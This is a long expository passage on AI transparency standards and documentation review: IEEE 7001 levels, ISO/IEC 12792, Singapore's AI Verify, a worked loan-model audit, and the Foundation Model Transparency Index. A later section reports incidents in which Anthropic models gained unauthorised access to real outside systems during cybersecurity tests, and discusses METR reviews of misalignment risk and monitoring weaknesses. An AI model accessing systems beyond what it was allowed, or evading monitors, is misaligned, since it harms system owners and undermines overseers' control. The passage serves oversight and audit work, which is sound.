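IEEE 7001-2021, the published version of the draft standard P7001, offers a ready-made scale for setting a level. It came out in March 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active and lets anyone read it for free.

The standard covers robots and software-only systems such as loan recommenders and chatbots. It has a scale for each of its five stakeholder groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level from 1 upwards requires the system to have a particular property, and the assessor checks whether that property is "demonstrably present".

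Winfield and colleagues explain how they turned transparency from a vague value into a yes-or-no test. After an accident, an investigator might be able to find out anything from nothing at all to a detailed timeline, and one can set thresholds along that range. They chose five levels as a compromise, because more would have given a finer scale but made neighbouring levels hard to tell apart.

Their paper gives the draft levels for two of the groups, in abbreviated versions that apply only to robots:

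| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
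| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The users' levels aren't cumulative, since a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual, so a score of 3 for users doesn't imply that there is a manual.

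The step from level 3 to level 4 for investigators is probably the most valuable in the table. The IEEE Standards Association article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders. Investigators who got the data could see what had gone wrong but not why.

The drafters chose to push designers beyond good current practice rather than just describe it. Most well-designed systems in 2021 already had Level 1 transparency or could easily add it, but some higher levels depended on methods still being researched. A score of 2 is therefore not a poor result, unlike 2 out of 5 in an exam.

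People who build systems don't rank the levels' difficulty in quite the intended order, in which each level is harder than the one below. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 designers, a term that in the standard includes developers and product managers, in late 2021. The survey used the general wording of the user levels from a 2021 draft. In that wording, level 2 is interactive training material, level 3 is a brief explanation of the system's latest activity, and level 5, which is blank in the robot version, is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user. Half of those who answered (16 of 32) called level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3. Level 5 was the hardest, at 26 of 32. The sample was small and mostly European, but the results are a reason not to treat level numbers as a measure of effort.

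### A toy bear and a hospital cleaner

The standard has two uses. A System Transparency Specification, written before or during a system's design, sets the levels the system must reach. A System Transparency Assessment determines which levels an existing system has reached. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with a fictional robot.

RoboTED, the subject of the assessment, is an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, motorised limbs, and cameras for eyes, which it uses to recognise faces. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might trip over it, become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for them. It also found that the bear had weak security and lacked an event log, without which accidents would be almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a log.

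nextVac, the subject of the specification, makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It starts by visiting such places and talking to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. Then it writes the transparency specification, followed by a product design and an ethical risk assessment of that design, and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

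| Stakeholder group | RoboTED: levels found | nextVac: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that covers the risks, and an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an online visual guide |
| General public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: it is plainly a machine, signals what it is doing, shows where its sensors are, and comes with public information on the data it stores |
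| Safety certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: the same kind of evidence for an industrial robot, plus a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 2: a time-stamped log | 3: the log also records high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment they can consult | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails |

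nextVac also records why it does not go higher. Users don't need a robot that answers questions, because this one has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. Investigators don't need logged reasons, because the cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. These notes may be the most useful part of the specification, since an outsider can dispute them. If nextVac later sells a version that learns its routes, the stated reason for stopping at level 3 no longer holds, and anyone who has read the document can see that.

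The vacuum cleaner's level for investigators is higher than that of the bear that talks to children, but the nextVac figures specify what the cleaner needs, while the RoboTED figures describe what the bear already has. The bear's assessment does not establish whether level 2 is enough, because an assessment can show a shortfall only when there is a specification to compare it with. Level 2 probably isn't enough for a toy whose worst hazards are psychological, since a log of inputs and movements would not explain why the chatbot told a child something frightening.

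In both cases, broad groupings also obscure some of the people affected. RoboTED's users are parents and children. The child is the one who might be deceived, but the manual that warns about this is for the parents. nextVac's visits include no conversations with patients, who will share the corridors with the machine. A bank could easily make the same mistake by consulting its loan officers but not its applicants.

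### Choosing the information items

The IEEE levels mostly specify the form of a disclosure and leave much of its content open. In *AI Watch*, a report from the European Commission's research service, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) scored how broadly and deeply the IEEE draft covered each requirement of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Record-keeping scored 0.75, but transparency and information for users scored only 0.22, because the Act requires specific contents in the instructions for use and the draft is mainly about explaining behaviour. The scores are rough, since two experts reviewed the draft and agreed them in discussion, but the difference is large.

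ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO and IEC published in November 2025, supplies the content. It is a taxonomy, a classified list of things one might disclose about an AI system, and it sorts them into four parts:

| Part | Some of its items | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | How the system changes loan officers' work |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, logging | For personal loans; not for mortgages |
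| Model | Features taken from the input, how the developer built the model, how correct its output is | Uses income, debts and repayment history; error rates by group |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | The two source tables, and how and when the developer joined them |

The list gives buyers and suppliers shared terms. If the bank asks for "precluded uses" and "data provenance" in its contract, the developer can't reasonably respond with general marketing material. The list also reminds teams of items they might overlook. A team that writes its own list is likely to include accuracy but forget dataset maintenance, or the comparison with alternative systems that ISO/IEC include under quality and performance.

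The list is also modular, which suits the way companies now build systems from other people's models. Suppose the bank adds an open-source language model to read payslips. It can refer to the model's existing documentation for the model-level items, leaving out any recommended uses unrelated to payslips, and write its own system-level items for the whole loan system.

In ISO/IEC 12792, ISO/IEC note that some items will not apply to some systems, and they leave each organisation to define the "appropriate level of transparency needed for its specific use case". One bank could disclose six items and another sixty, and both could cite the standard. This is a reasonable choice for a document meant to cover every kind of AI system in every country, but an applicant learns almost nothing from a bank's claim to follow the standard until she sees which items the bank picked.

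### Where the requirements come from

Two other ISO/IEC standards help make sure that somebody in the bank does this work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system on individuals, groups and society.

The process starts with the findings of the impact assessment, which should establish who could be harmed and how, and therefore who needs information and how urgently. For the loan system, the assessment might show that a refusal based on a mistyped income could make someone lose the car she needs for work, which is a reason to give her the income figure with the refusal rather than six weeks later. In nextVac's case, an ethical risk assessment served much the same purpose.

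The management system assigns an owner to each later step. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk*, which matches the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 to the Singapore testing framework, lists controls for impact assessment, system requirements, event logs and information to interested parties, including the communication of incidents. It matches only the controls on information to interested parties to transparency. Impact assessment goes with safety and social well-being, and logging goes with several other principles. A bank that gave its transparency officer only the "transparency" row would therefore omit the assessment that identifies who needs information and the records that the information comes from.

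An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI. It may show that the bank has a process for writing refusal letters, but the letters may still be incomprehensible.

### Which group does a refused applicant belong to?

IEEE 7001 has no group for people affected by a decision. A refused applicant could count as a user or as a member of the general public. The classification matters because the levels Winfield and colleagues describe for the public don't include reasons for a decision.

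In the standard's credit-scoring example, which Schor and colleagues reproduce, a loans company asks its scoring provider for more transparency. The example classes the loan applicants as "non-expert end-users" who deserve a chance to understand why the system assessed them as it did and to seek redress. The standard defines such users as people who interact with a system every day or only briefly, so an applicant who fills in one web form qualifies. The example recommends levels 1, 2 and 3 for users.

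Of these, only level 3 would tell her why the bank turned her down. General principles of operation and interactive training material would only tell her how scoring works. Since the user levels aren't cumulative in the published draft, a bank could report "users: levels 1 and 2", the same profile as RoboTED and nextVac, without giving her any reasons. The loan officer surely counts as a user too, so the bank could reach level 3 by showing him an explanation that she never sees. The bank should therefore score the applicant and the loan officer separately.

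Level 3 may also be too little. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 of the designers, showing each one level and one of two scenarios from the standard. All those who saw the credit scenario found the level they were shown incomplete, unrealistic or badly suited to the situation. One, who works in finance, said that applicants need to know what to do next and how to improve their score; without that, an explanation is "just a justification from the provider". The standard's example doesn't recommend Level 4, the "what would you do if" function, but that level comes closest to meeting this need because an applicant could ask what would happen if she paid off a card.

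The customer whose credit limit the bank cuts after overnight scoring is worse off, because he never interacts with the system and so can only count as a member of the public. US law gives him more protection by requiring lenders to explain the specific reasons for adverse actions, even those based on black-box algorithms, as the World Bank notes. A bank that relied on the IEEE groups alone could meet every level it had set and still owe him an explanation under US law.

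### The bank's specification and its gaps

Suppose the bank writes its specification before it buys the loan system and assesses the system a month before release. It uses the levels from the IEEE draft, adapted from robots to loans, and adds its own requirements for what the levels don't cover.

| Stakeholder | Must be able to | Required | Found before release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Judge when to override the recommendation | User levels 1 and 3: a manual with error rates, and reasons on screen | A clear manual; a score on screen without reasons | Level 3 missing |
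| Refused applicant | Correct a wrong figure or contest the refusal | User level 3, with figures and a contact; 45 of 50 in a trial can name the main factor | The letter has all the items; 38 of 50 could name the factor | Present, but short of the pass mark |
| Customer scored overnight | Learn of the scoring and contest a cut in his limit | Public level 2, plus reasons (no IEEE level) | A web page on data use; no letter | No reasons |
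| Auditor or regulator | Repeat the tests, group by group | Certifier level 2, plus the test data | A full test report; the developer is keeping the data | Can read the results but not repeat them |
| Investigator of a complaint | Reconstruct a single refusal | Investigator level 4, plus the model version | Inputs and recommendations with times, in the bank's own format | At level 2, with no version |
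| Lawyer or expert witness | Check whether the bank weighed the risks | Lawyer level 2: a risk assessment | Complete and available | None |

The bank can leave some gaps longer than others, even though they look alike in the last column. It can rewrite the letter and rerun the trial at any time, and applicants it refuses in the meantime are only somewhat worse informed. The log is more urgent because if the bank goes live at level 2 and adds reasons six months later, it may never be able to explain the refusals it made in between. It could rerun the model on the logged inputs, but only if it knows which version it used for each refusal and has kept a copy.

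The auditor's gap shows why buyers should write the specification before the purchase. A bank has some bargaining power if it asks for the test data while it is still choosing between suppliers. If it waits until a month before release, it has very little and may have to pay for an independent test on fresh data.

For each gap, the bank can fix the system, narrow its use or accept the shortfall. Narrowing suits the overnight scoring, which can wait until there is a letter to go with it. If the bank accepts a gap, it should record who accepted it, why and until when. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives an open record of this kind for a mock credit-risk model. It lists the transparency criteria that the company did not fully meet, including telling end users how it uses their personal data. Checking the manual, the log and the test report themselves is a separate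 job for an assessor.

### How much a level proves

A system complies with the IEEE draft if it reaches level 1 for a single stakeholder group. With five groups and scores from 0 to 5, there are 7,776 possible profiles, and all of them comply except the one that scores 0 for every group. For example, a bank would comply if it gave its loan officers a decent manual and gave the other groups no information.

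Winfield and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that it would be misleading to state simply that a system complies, and that a correct description gives the level and its evidence for every group. The bank with the manual would have to report 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. They also argue that the right levels depend on the harm a system could do if it failed. A music recommender might need very little transparency and a safety-critical system much more, so it would be wrong to set a single high threshold for all systems.

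The argument against a single threshold is sound, and the full profile is a good answer for people who ask for it, but many won't. The bank with the manual could truthfully be called "compliant with IEEE 7001", and applicants would have no reason to know that a fuller profile exists. It would have been better to reserve "compliant" for systems that meet a published specification.

Setting levels by risk has a different weakness because the organisation usually judges its own risk. nextVac asks for level 4 where level 2 would be cheaper, but it is fictional and the drafters describe it as having a reputation for responsible design. The real designers surveyed by Schor and colleagues were less keen. Only 10 of 40 said they were likely to provide user level 3 in future, 14 said so of level 4, and 24 cited lack of time as an obstacle. A bank can make its judgement more credible by fixing the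 levels before design starts, publishing its reasons for not going higher, and letting applicants and the regulator comment on them.

The more serious objection is that the test checks whether something is present, not whether it is good. Suppose the refusal letter reads, "your application did not meet our lending criteria". This briefly explains the system's latest activity, so a hurried assessor could accept it as meeting level 3. A careful assessor could reject it, because the standard defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to causes and meaningful to the recipient, and this sentence is at best honest. But the standard lets assessors decide what counts as meaningful, and they may disagree.

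Outside reviewers found the same problem. Soler Garrido and colleagues judged that terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" need more precise definitions for different assessors to reach the same result, and that it isn't obvious how to assess the highest levels. One designer whom Schor and colleagues interviewed tried to apply level 1 by asking himself whether he had provided accessible information, and answered, "Nope, can't answer that question". He wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know, and whether any of them had a disability.

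The presence of an explanation function is also weaker evidence of transparency than it was when the drafters wrote the requirements. In 2021, a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art. A language model can now produce a fluent answer for almost any system, whether or not the answer matches what the system computed.

The bank's pass mark is one way to add a measure of quality to a presence test. A result of 38 out of 50 suggests that between about 63% and 86% of all applicants would name the main factor, so the letter clearly misses a target of 90%. But a letter that scored exactly 45 would pass even though the true share might be as low as 79%. A larger trial would narrow the range. The trial also doesn't test whether the letter gives the right factor, so somebody has to check that against the model.

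The drafters wrote 7001 as an "umbrella" standard and expected later variants for fields such as vehicles and healthcare to define the levels more precisely. They named such variants as one sign of the standard's success. A variant for credit could define what "accessible" means in a refusal letter. IEEE lists no active projects from the working group that wrote the standard.

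## Checking documents and records before release

Once the bank has specified what evidence it needs, a reviewer has to judge the quality of that evidence. For the loan system, she compares what the developer and the bank have written with what their software recorded while they built and tested the system.

### What a reviewer reads

People write documents for a reader, usually after the work is over, while software creates records as the work happens. Records are often better evidence because nobody has polished them, but an applicant couldn't use a log file, so a reviewer needs both.

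| Item | What it should contain | For the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from, why and how someone collected them, how they changed, known gaps | The two source tables, the join, the share of people with short credit histories |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results overall and by group, limits | Personal loans only; error rates for groups A and B |
| System card | How the model works with rules, people and other software; risks and safeguards | The cut-off, the loan officer's role, the route to human review |
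| Evaluation factsheet | What a test measured, on which data and model version, with what settings and result | The test population, the version, the date and the script |
| User instructions | What to do with an output and when to distrust it | The loan officers' manual |
| Version history | What changed, when, and who approved it | Code, settings and data for each version |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, times and what people did next | Each application, recommendation and final decision |

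Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a paper published in 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, in which developers would report results for separate groups of people as well as overall. Companies use these names loosely, and one company's model card may contain what another puts in a system card, so the reviewer should look for the content, whatever the document is called.

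Under Singapore's AI Verify framework, developers should track the code version, parameters, source data and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training) for every version of a model. Logs should cover all inputs and outputs and show whether a human accepted or rejected each recommendation. A provenance record should give the source of the data and their labels, who the labellers were, and how the data changed over time. One check covers how well the developer joined any datasets, the step that produced the loan system's 300 faulty records. AI Verify lists these requirements under reproducibility and data governance, so the reviewer has to read those chapters too.

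### From principle to evidence in AI Verify

Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation publish the framework. According to AI Verify's website, the pilot version came out in May 2022, and the current version, released on 29 May 2025, added coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The website lists developers, internal compliance teams and external auditors among the intended users.

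The framework links a principle to an outcome, a process for achieving it, and evidence that a reviewer can examine. One outcome under transparency is that the organisation tells users and other relevant parties what they need to know at suitable points in the system's life. One process for achieving this is to tell people who use the system, or are affected by it, which factors led to a decision and whether the decision was automated. The evidence is a document showing that the organisation told end users the factors. The organisation then marks the check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

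The framework has 13 transparency checks:

| Process | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write a policy on communicating with consumers | The policy |
| Tell relevant stakeholders that a product or service uses AI | The message |
| Label AI-generated content (generative AI only) | The labels or disclosures |
| Give the factors behind a decision and say whether it was automated | A message to end users with the factors |
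| Consult end users early in development | A record of the communication |
| Report accuracy, intended uses, limitations and risks | A model card, system card or report |
| Explain the system's purpose and proper use | Guidance to end users |
| Follow data protection law | An internal policy that requires this |
| Publish a privacy policy that covers the AI system | The policy on the website |
| Have a process for telling end users about incidents | A communication plan |
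| Let outsiders report harm, and protect whistleblowers | A description of the reporting process |
| Publish general information on the organisation's use of AI | The website or similar |
| Publish model or system cards where the public interest warrants it or they would help build trust | The published card |

The evidence for a check sometimes covers less than the process it is meant to prove. The check on decision factors covers people "impacted by the system", but its evidence mentions only end users. If the bank has told only its loan officers, it can produce the document, but it should still answer "No" because it has not carried out the process.

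Few of these checks test whether anyone understood the information. The labelling check suggests interviews, questionnaires and observation of users, but it applies only to generative AI. A separate accountability check recommends testing whether user instructions are adequate. The bank's trial of its refusal letter with 50 applicants therefore goes further than the transparency chapter requires.

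Published totals differ between versions, so counting the checks in the framework itself is safer. The May 2025 document has 112 numbered items. Five are technical tests, which run the system and measure its behaviour, and the other 107 are process checks, which require documentary evidence. The website shows 106 checks, 15 of them on transparency. It probably counts only the items for generative AI, since its figures for seven of the eleven principles match the document's when counted that way, though its figure for transparency does not. The loan system is a traditional model, so ten items for generative AI do not apply, which leaves 102 items, including 12 on transparency.

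A completion rate also depends on which checks the organisation marks as not applicable. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) gives results for a fictional company's credit-risk model under the older version, which had 85 process checks, only 8 of them on transparency. The company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "N/A" to 24. It completed 38% of all the checks, or 52% of those it considered applicable. The reviewer should therefore examine the "N/A" answers as closely as the "Yes" answers.

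### What the technical tests add

None of the technical tests in AI Verify falls under transparency. For a traditional model, they cover fairness, robustness and explainability. In the explainability test, software calculates how much each input contributed to the predictions. For generative AI, the framework relies more on benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output.

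The mock credit report shows that these tests can reveal much that a checklist would not. The fictional model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% on the altered data. Gender differences on the chosen fairness measures were small, at 4 percentage points or less. The explainability test ranked the loan amount and income as the most important inputs, followed by age, gender and race.

The last result matters a great deal for transparency, because an applicant would surely want to know that a lender's model used her race. The report advises the company to consider sharing the factors with stakeholders, but says it could group them into generic, non-sensitive categories if sharing them would compromise intellectual property, confidential information, or the system's safety and integrity. The company could then tell applicants that "personal characteristics" affected the score. It would have a document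 to show for the check on decision factors, but an applicant still wouldn't know that the model used her race, the fact she would be most likely to object to.

Technical tests also leave out what checklists cover. The software can rank inputs perfectly even if no one sends the ranking to an applicant. A ranking across all predictions also does not explain why one applicant was refused, which raises the separate problem of testing explanations.

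### Tracing one claim

One gap in the bank's specification was that the auditor could read the developer's test results but not repeat the tests, because the developer was keeping the data. Suppose the developer has since agreed to share the data. The developer states in its model card that the model is "correct for 79% of applicants". The reviewer traces this claim in six steps.

1. She asks what the claim means. The developer says that it concerns version 2.1, which the bank is about to release, and 2,000 people from past records. "Correct" means that the model approved someone who repaid or refused someone who did not. All 2,000 had received loans, because nobody else has a repayment record, so the card should say "borrowers" and not "applicants".
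2. She finds the test run. The evaluation factsheet names a run on 3 March, whose output file lists the 2,000 recommendations beside the outcomes. They agree in 1,580 cases, which is indeed 79%.
3. She identifies the model version. The run record includes a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The hash matches version 2.0. The developer trained version 2.1 two weeks later and copied the old figure into the new card.
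4. She checks the dataset. Comparing customer numbers, she finds that 200 of the 2,000 people were also in the training data for both versions. Version 2.0 was correct for 194 of those 200, but for only 1,386 of the other 1,800, or 77%.
5. She repeats the test with version 2.1 on the 1,800 people whom neither version had seen. It is correct for 1,368 of them, or 76%.
6. She asks the intended readers. The loan officers' manual turns the card's figure into "wrong about one time in five". She asks ten officers how often the system errs, and eight remember this. The claim has reached them, but the true error rate is closer to one in four.

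If she had stopped after the second step, she would have confirmed the claim. Recounting saved outputs catches mistakes in arithmetic, but it can't show that the developer tested the wrong version or tested it on people from the training data. The fall from 77% to 76% could easily be chance. Most of the error in the card comes from the overlap between the training and test data.

Her review may turn up four kinds of fault, and each needs a different comparison:

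| Quality | Question | Compare the card with | Fault in the loan system's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does it cover everything required? | The bank's specification | No error rates by group |
| Accuracy | Is it true of what the developer tested? | Test outputs and data | 79% should have been 77% |
| Currency | Is it true of the version about to go live? | The release record | The figure is for version 2.0, not 2.1 |
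| Accessibility | Can the intended readers obtain and understand it? | The readers' own experience | A warning about short credit histories sits in a portal that loan officers can't open |

Completeness is the easiest of the four to check, since a reviewer can compare a card's headings with a list in a few minutes. Reviewers may therefore be tempted to check nothing else. However, if the developer added the missing error rates by group but calculated them from the same faulty test, the card would be more complete and also contain more false figures.

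Keeping documentation current depends more on a routine than on a clever test. AI Verify asks organisations to store a model's risk documentation with the model file and raise it at the review before deployment. A developer that did this, and required a new test run for every new model file, would have been unlikely to carry the 79% forward without anyone noticing. The bank also has to give the corrected figure to the loan officers who remember "one time in five".

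A reviewer rarely has time to trace every claim. She should choose those that would do the most damage if false, and add a few at random so that the developer can't predict which records to tidy. She must choose the claims herself, because a developer will naturally offer the ones whose records are in good order.

Tracing the card's claims back to the records cannot reveal what the card omits. If the developer ran seven tests and reported only the most flattering result, that result might match its record perfectly. The reviewer also has to start from the list of all test runs and ask why six are missing from the card. Financial auditors work in both directions for the same reason.

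Even the list of records may have gaps. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes an example. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, but had left out another set from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed that set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

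A reviewer would not have found the fourth incident by checking the three disclosed ones, however carefully. It came to light because Anthropic had to gather records for an outsider, so outside review can help even if the outsider finds nothing.

### What a document check cannot show

A document can prove that a policy exists, but not that anyone follows it. For example, the evidence for the AI Verify check on incidents is a communication plan. Before release there have been no incidents with real customers, so a plan may be all that the bank has. But the plan might name an employee who has left, or rely on a mailing list that nobody maintains. To find such problems, the reviewer could run a drill by inventing an incident and timing how long the bank takes to prepare a draft notice for the right customers.

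Records from a pilot can also show whether people follow a policy. For example, a manual might tell loan officers to check each applicant's stated income against a payslip before accepting a recommendation. If the pilot's log shows that officers usually accept within five seconds of opening the file, they can't be checking many payslips. AI Verify's requirement to log whether a human accepted or rejected the recommendation helps with this check, but the log would also need to record when the officer opened the file and when they accepted the recommendation.

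A reviewer may also answer "Yes" based on somebody's word. She can grade the support for each answer using four levels: the developer's statement, a document, a matching record from the time, or her own repeat of the test. The loan model's 79% was supported by the developer's statement and a document, but it would have failed a check against the run record, which listed a different version. If a report gives only "Yes", readers can't tell what support the reviewer had.

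AI Verify sets very different standards for claims about models from outside suppliers. For one check, the organisation tests the supplier's accuracy claim on a test set it has put together itself, which is strong evidence. For another, it documents its effort to understand how the supplier built the model, so it could mark the check "Yes" even if the supplier never answered its questions.

The same document can also support many answers. Ten of the framework's 112 items refer to model or system cards, under transparency, safety, robustness, accountability and human oversight. Two of the robustness items require the same evidence, a model card with intended uses, risks and limitations. All ten answers may therefore rest on a single card, and if that card is wrong, the "Yes" answers based on it are wrong too.

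### Reviewers inside and outside the company

An internal reviewer knows where the records are, can start work before the design is fixed, and can ask engineers directly why a test run is missing. But she works for the organisation that wants to release the system. AI Verify requires reviewers to be distinct from the people who train and deploy a model, but a reviewer may still report to the manager who set the release date.

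An outside reviewer has less of a conflict but depends on the company for access. Companies can combine internal and outside review. Anthropic published both an internal review and an independent one by METR with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), so readers could compare the findings. In a later review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and the non-public evidence it had used. This is a simple and useful practice because readers can see which parts of the argument they could check for themselves.

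A review can also change the document under review. METR (2026) published both its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated version that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. An appendix explained how the two versions differed. Without the original, readers would have seen only a report and a review that matched, and would not have known what METR first thought.

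METR's October 2026 review shows how much can depend on which version of a document the reviewer sees. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report with some passages removed. In the section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

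In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. The only private material they read was the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

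Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since details of what monitors miss could help someone evade them, but even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least lets readers locate the disagreement, because it divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Anthropic and METR both called the risk "low", but those ratings alone don't show that METR's conclusion relies mostly on the first kind of claim. If the next model is much more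 capable, that support weakens, and the monitoring will matter more.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes but did not alter any conclusion. This is reassuring about that review, but readers cannot know about reviews that a company vetoed.

METR worked under different terms in November. It received far more private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential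 information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning from this, but they know how much they are missing, which they wouldn't know if the company had quietly cut the passages. A bank could apply the same rule to its outside reviewer. The bank could keep a trade secret out of the published review, but the review would have to state that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

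The November work also included METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's public report had placed the models below that threshold, though the company admitted it was less confident in that assessment.

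According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If this account is right, a reviewer who checked the public sentence against the company's central estimate would have found that they matched, but the sentence still sounded more certain than the company was. Checking a card for accuracy should therefore include checking whether it has dropped the uncertainty in the records.

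Not everyone accepts METR as an independent reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

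The essay is a polemic, and its suspicions about where METR's funding comes from are, by its own account, partly guesswork. Its points about size, social ties and revocable access are harder to dismiss. METR called a report "far from adequate", which counts against the idea that it only tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear, but a reviewer with fewer ties might still have gone further.

How much a reviewer's independence matters depends on the kind of claim she makes. If the loan system's reviewer reports that version 2.1 is correct for 1,368 of 1,800 people, anyone with the model and the data can repeat the count, so her independence hardly matters. It matters much more if she reports that "the risk is low", because no one can repeat a test to check that claim and readers have to rely on her judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk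 of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring that risk.

The bank's claims are mostly of the first kind, so an outside reviewer can do a lot for it at modest cost. The bank's own staff can trace all the important figures, and the reviewer can choose a few and trace them again. The contract should give her the unredacted records and the right to publish what she finds. She should also start early enough for the bank to act on the result. METR's October review appeared about three months after the date for which it assessed the risk. In that time, a lender could have refused thousands of people because of a faulty card.

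## How complete published documentation is

The loan system's reviewer could trace claims back to the developer's records because the bank had negotiated access to them. Most people outside an AI company have only what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much companies publish. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other organisations put into their own products.

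Researchers from several US universities have published the Index three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since released newer models.

### How the Index team scores a company

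The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and awards one point for every yes. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and seven sent a report that addressed every indicator. The team chose six others it considered too important to leave out and compiled their reports from websites, model cards, technical papers and regulatory filings. It also gave an AI agent the same task. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. People still had to check the agent's findings, because some passages only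 looked relevant.

Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and could reply, and on average the companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average in this phase, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company can earn a point by publishing a missing fact while the team is still scoring. This benefits the public, but the final score then partly reflects the team's persistence as well as the company's disclosure habits.

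### One indicator in detail

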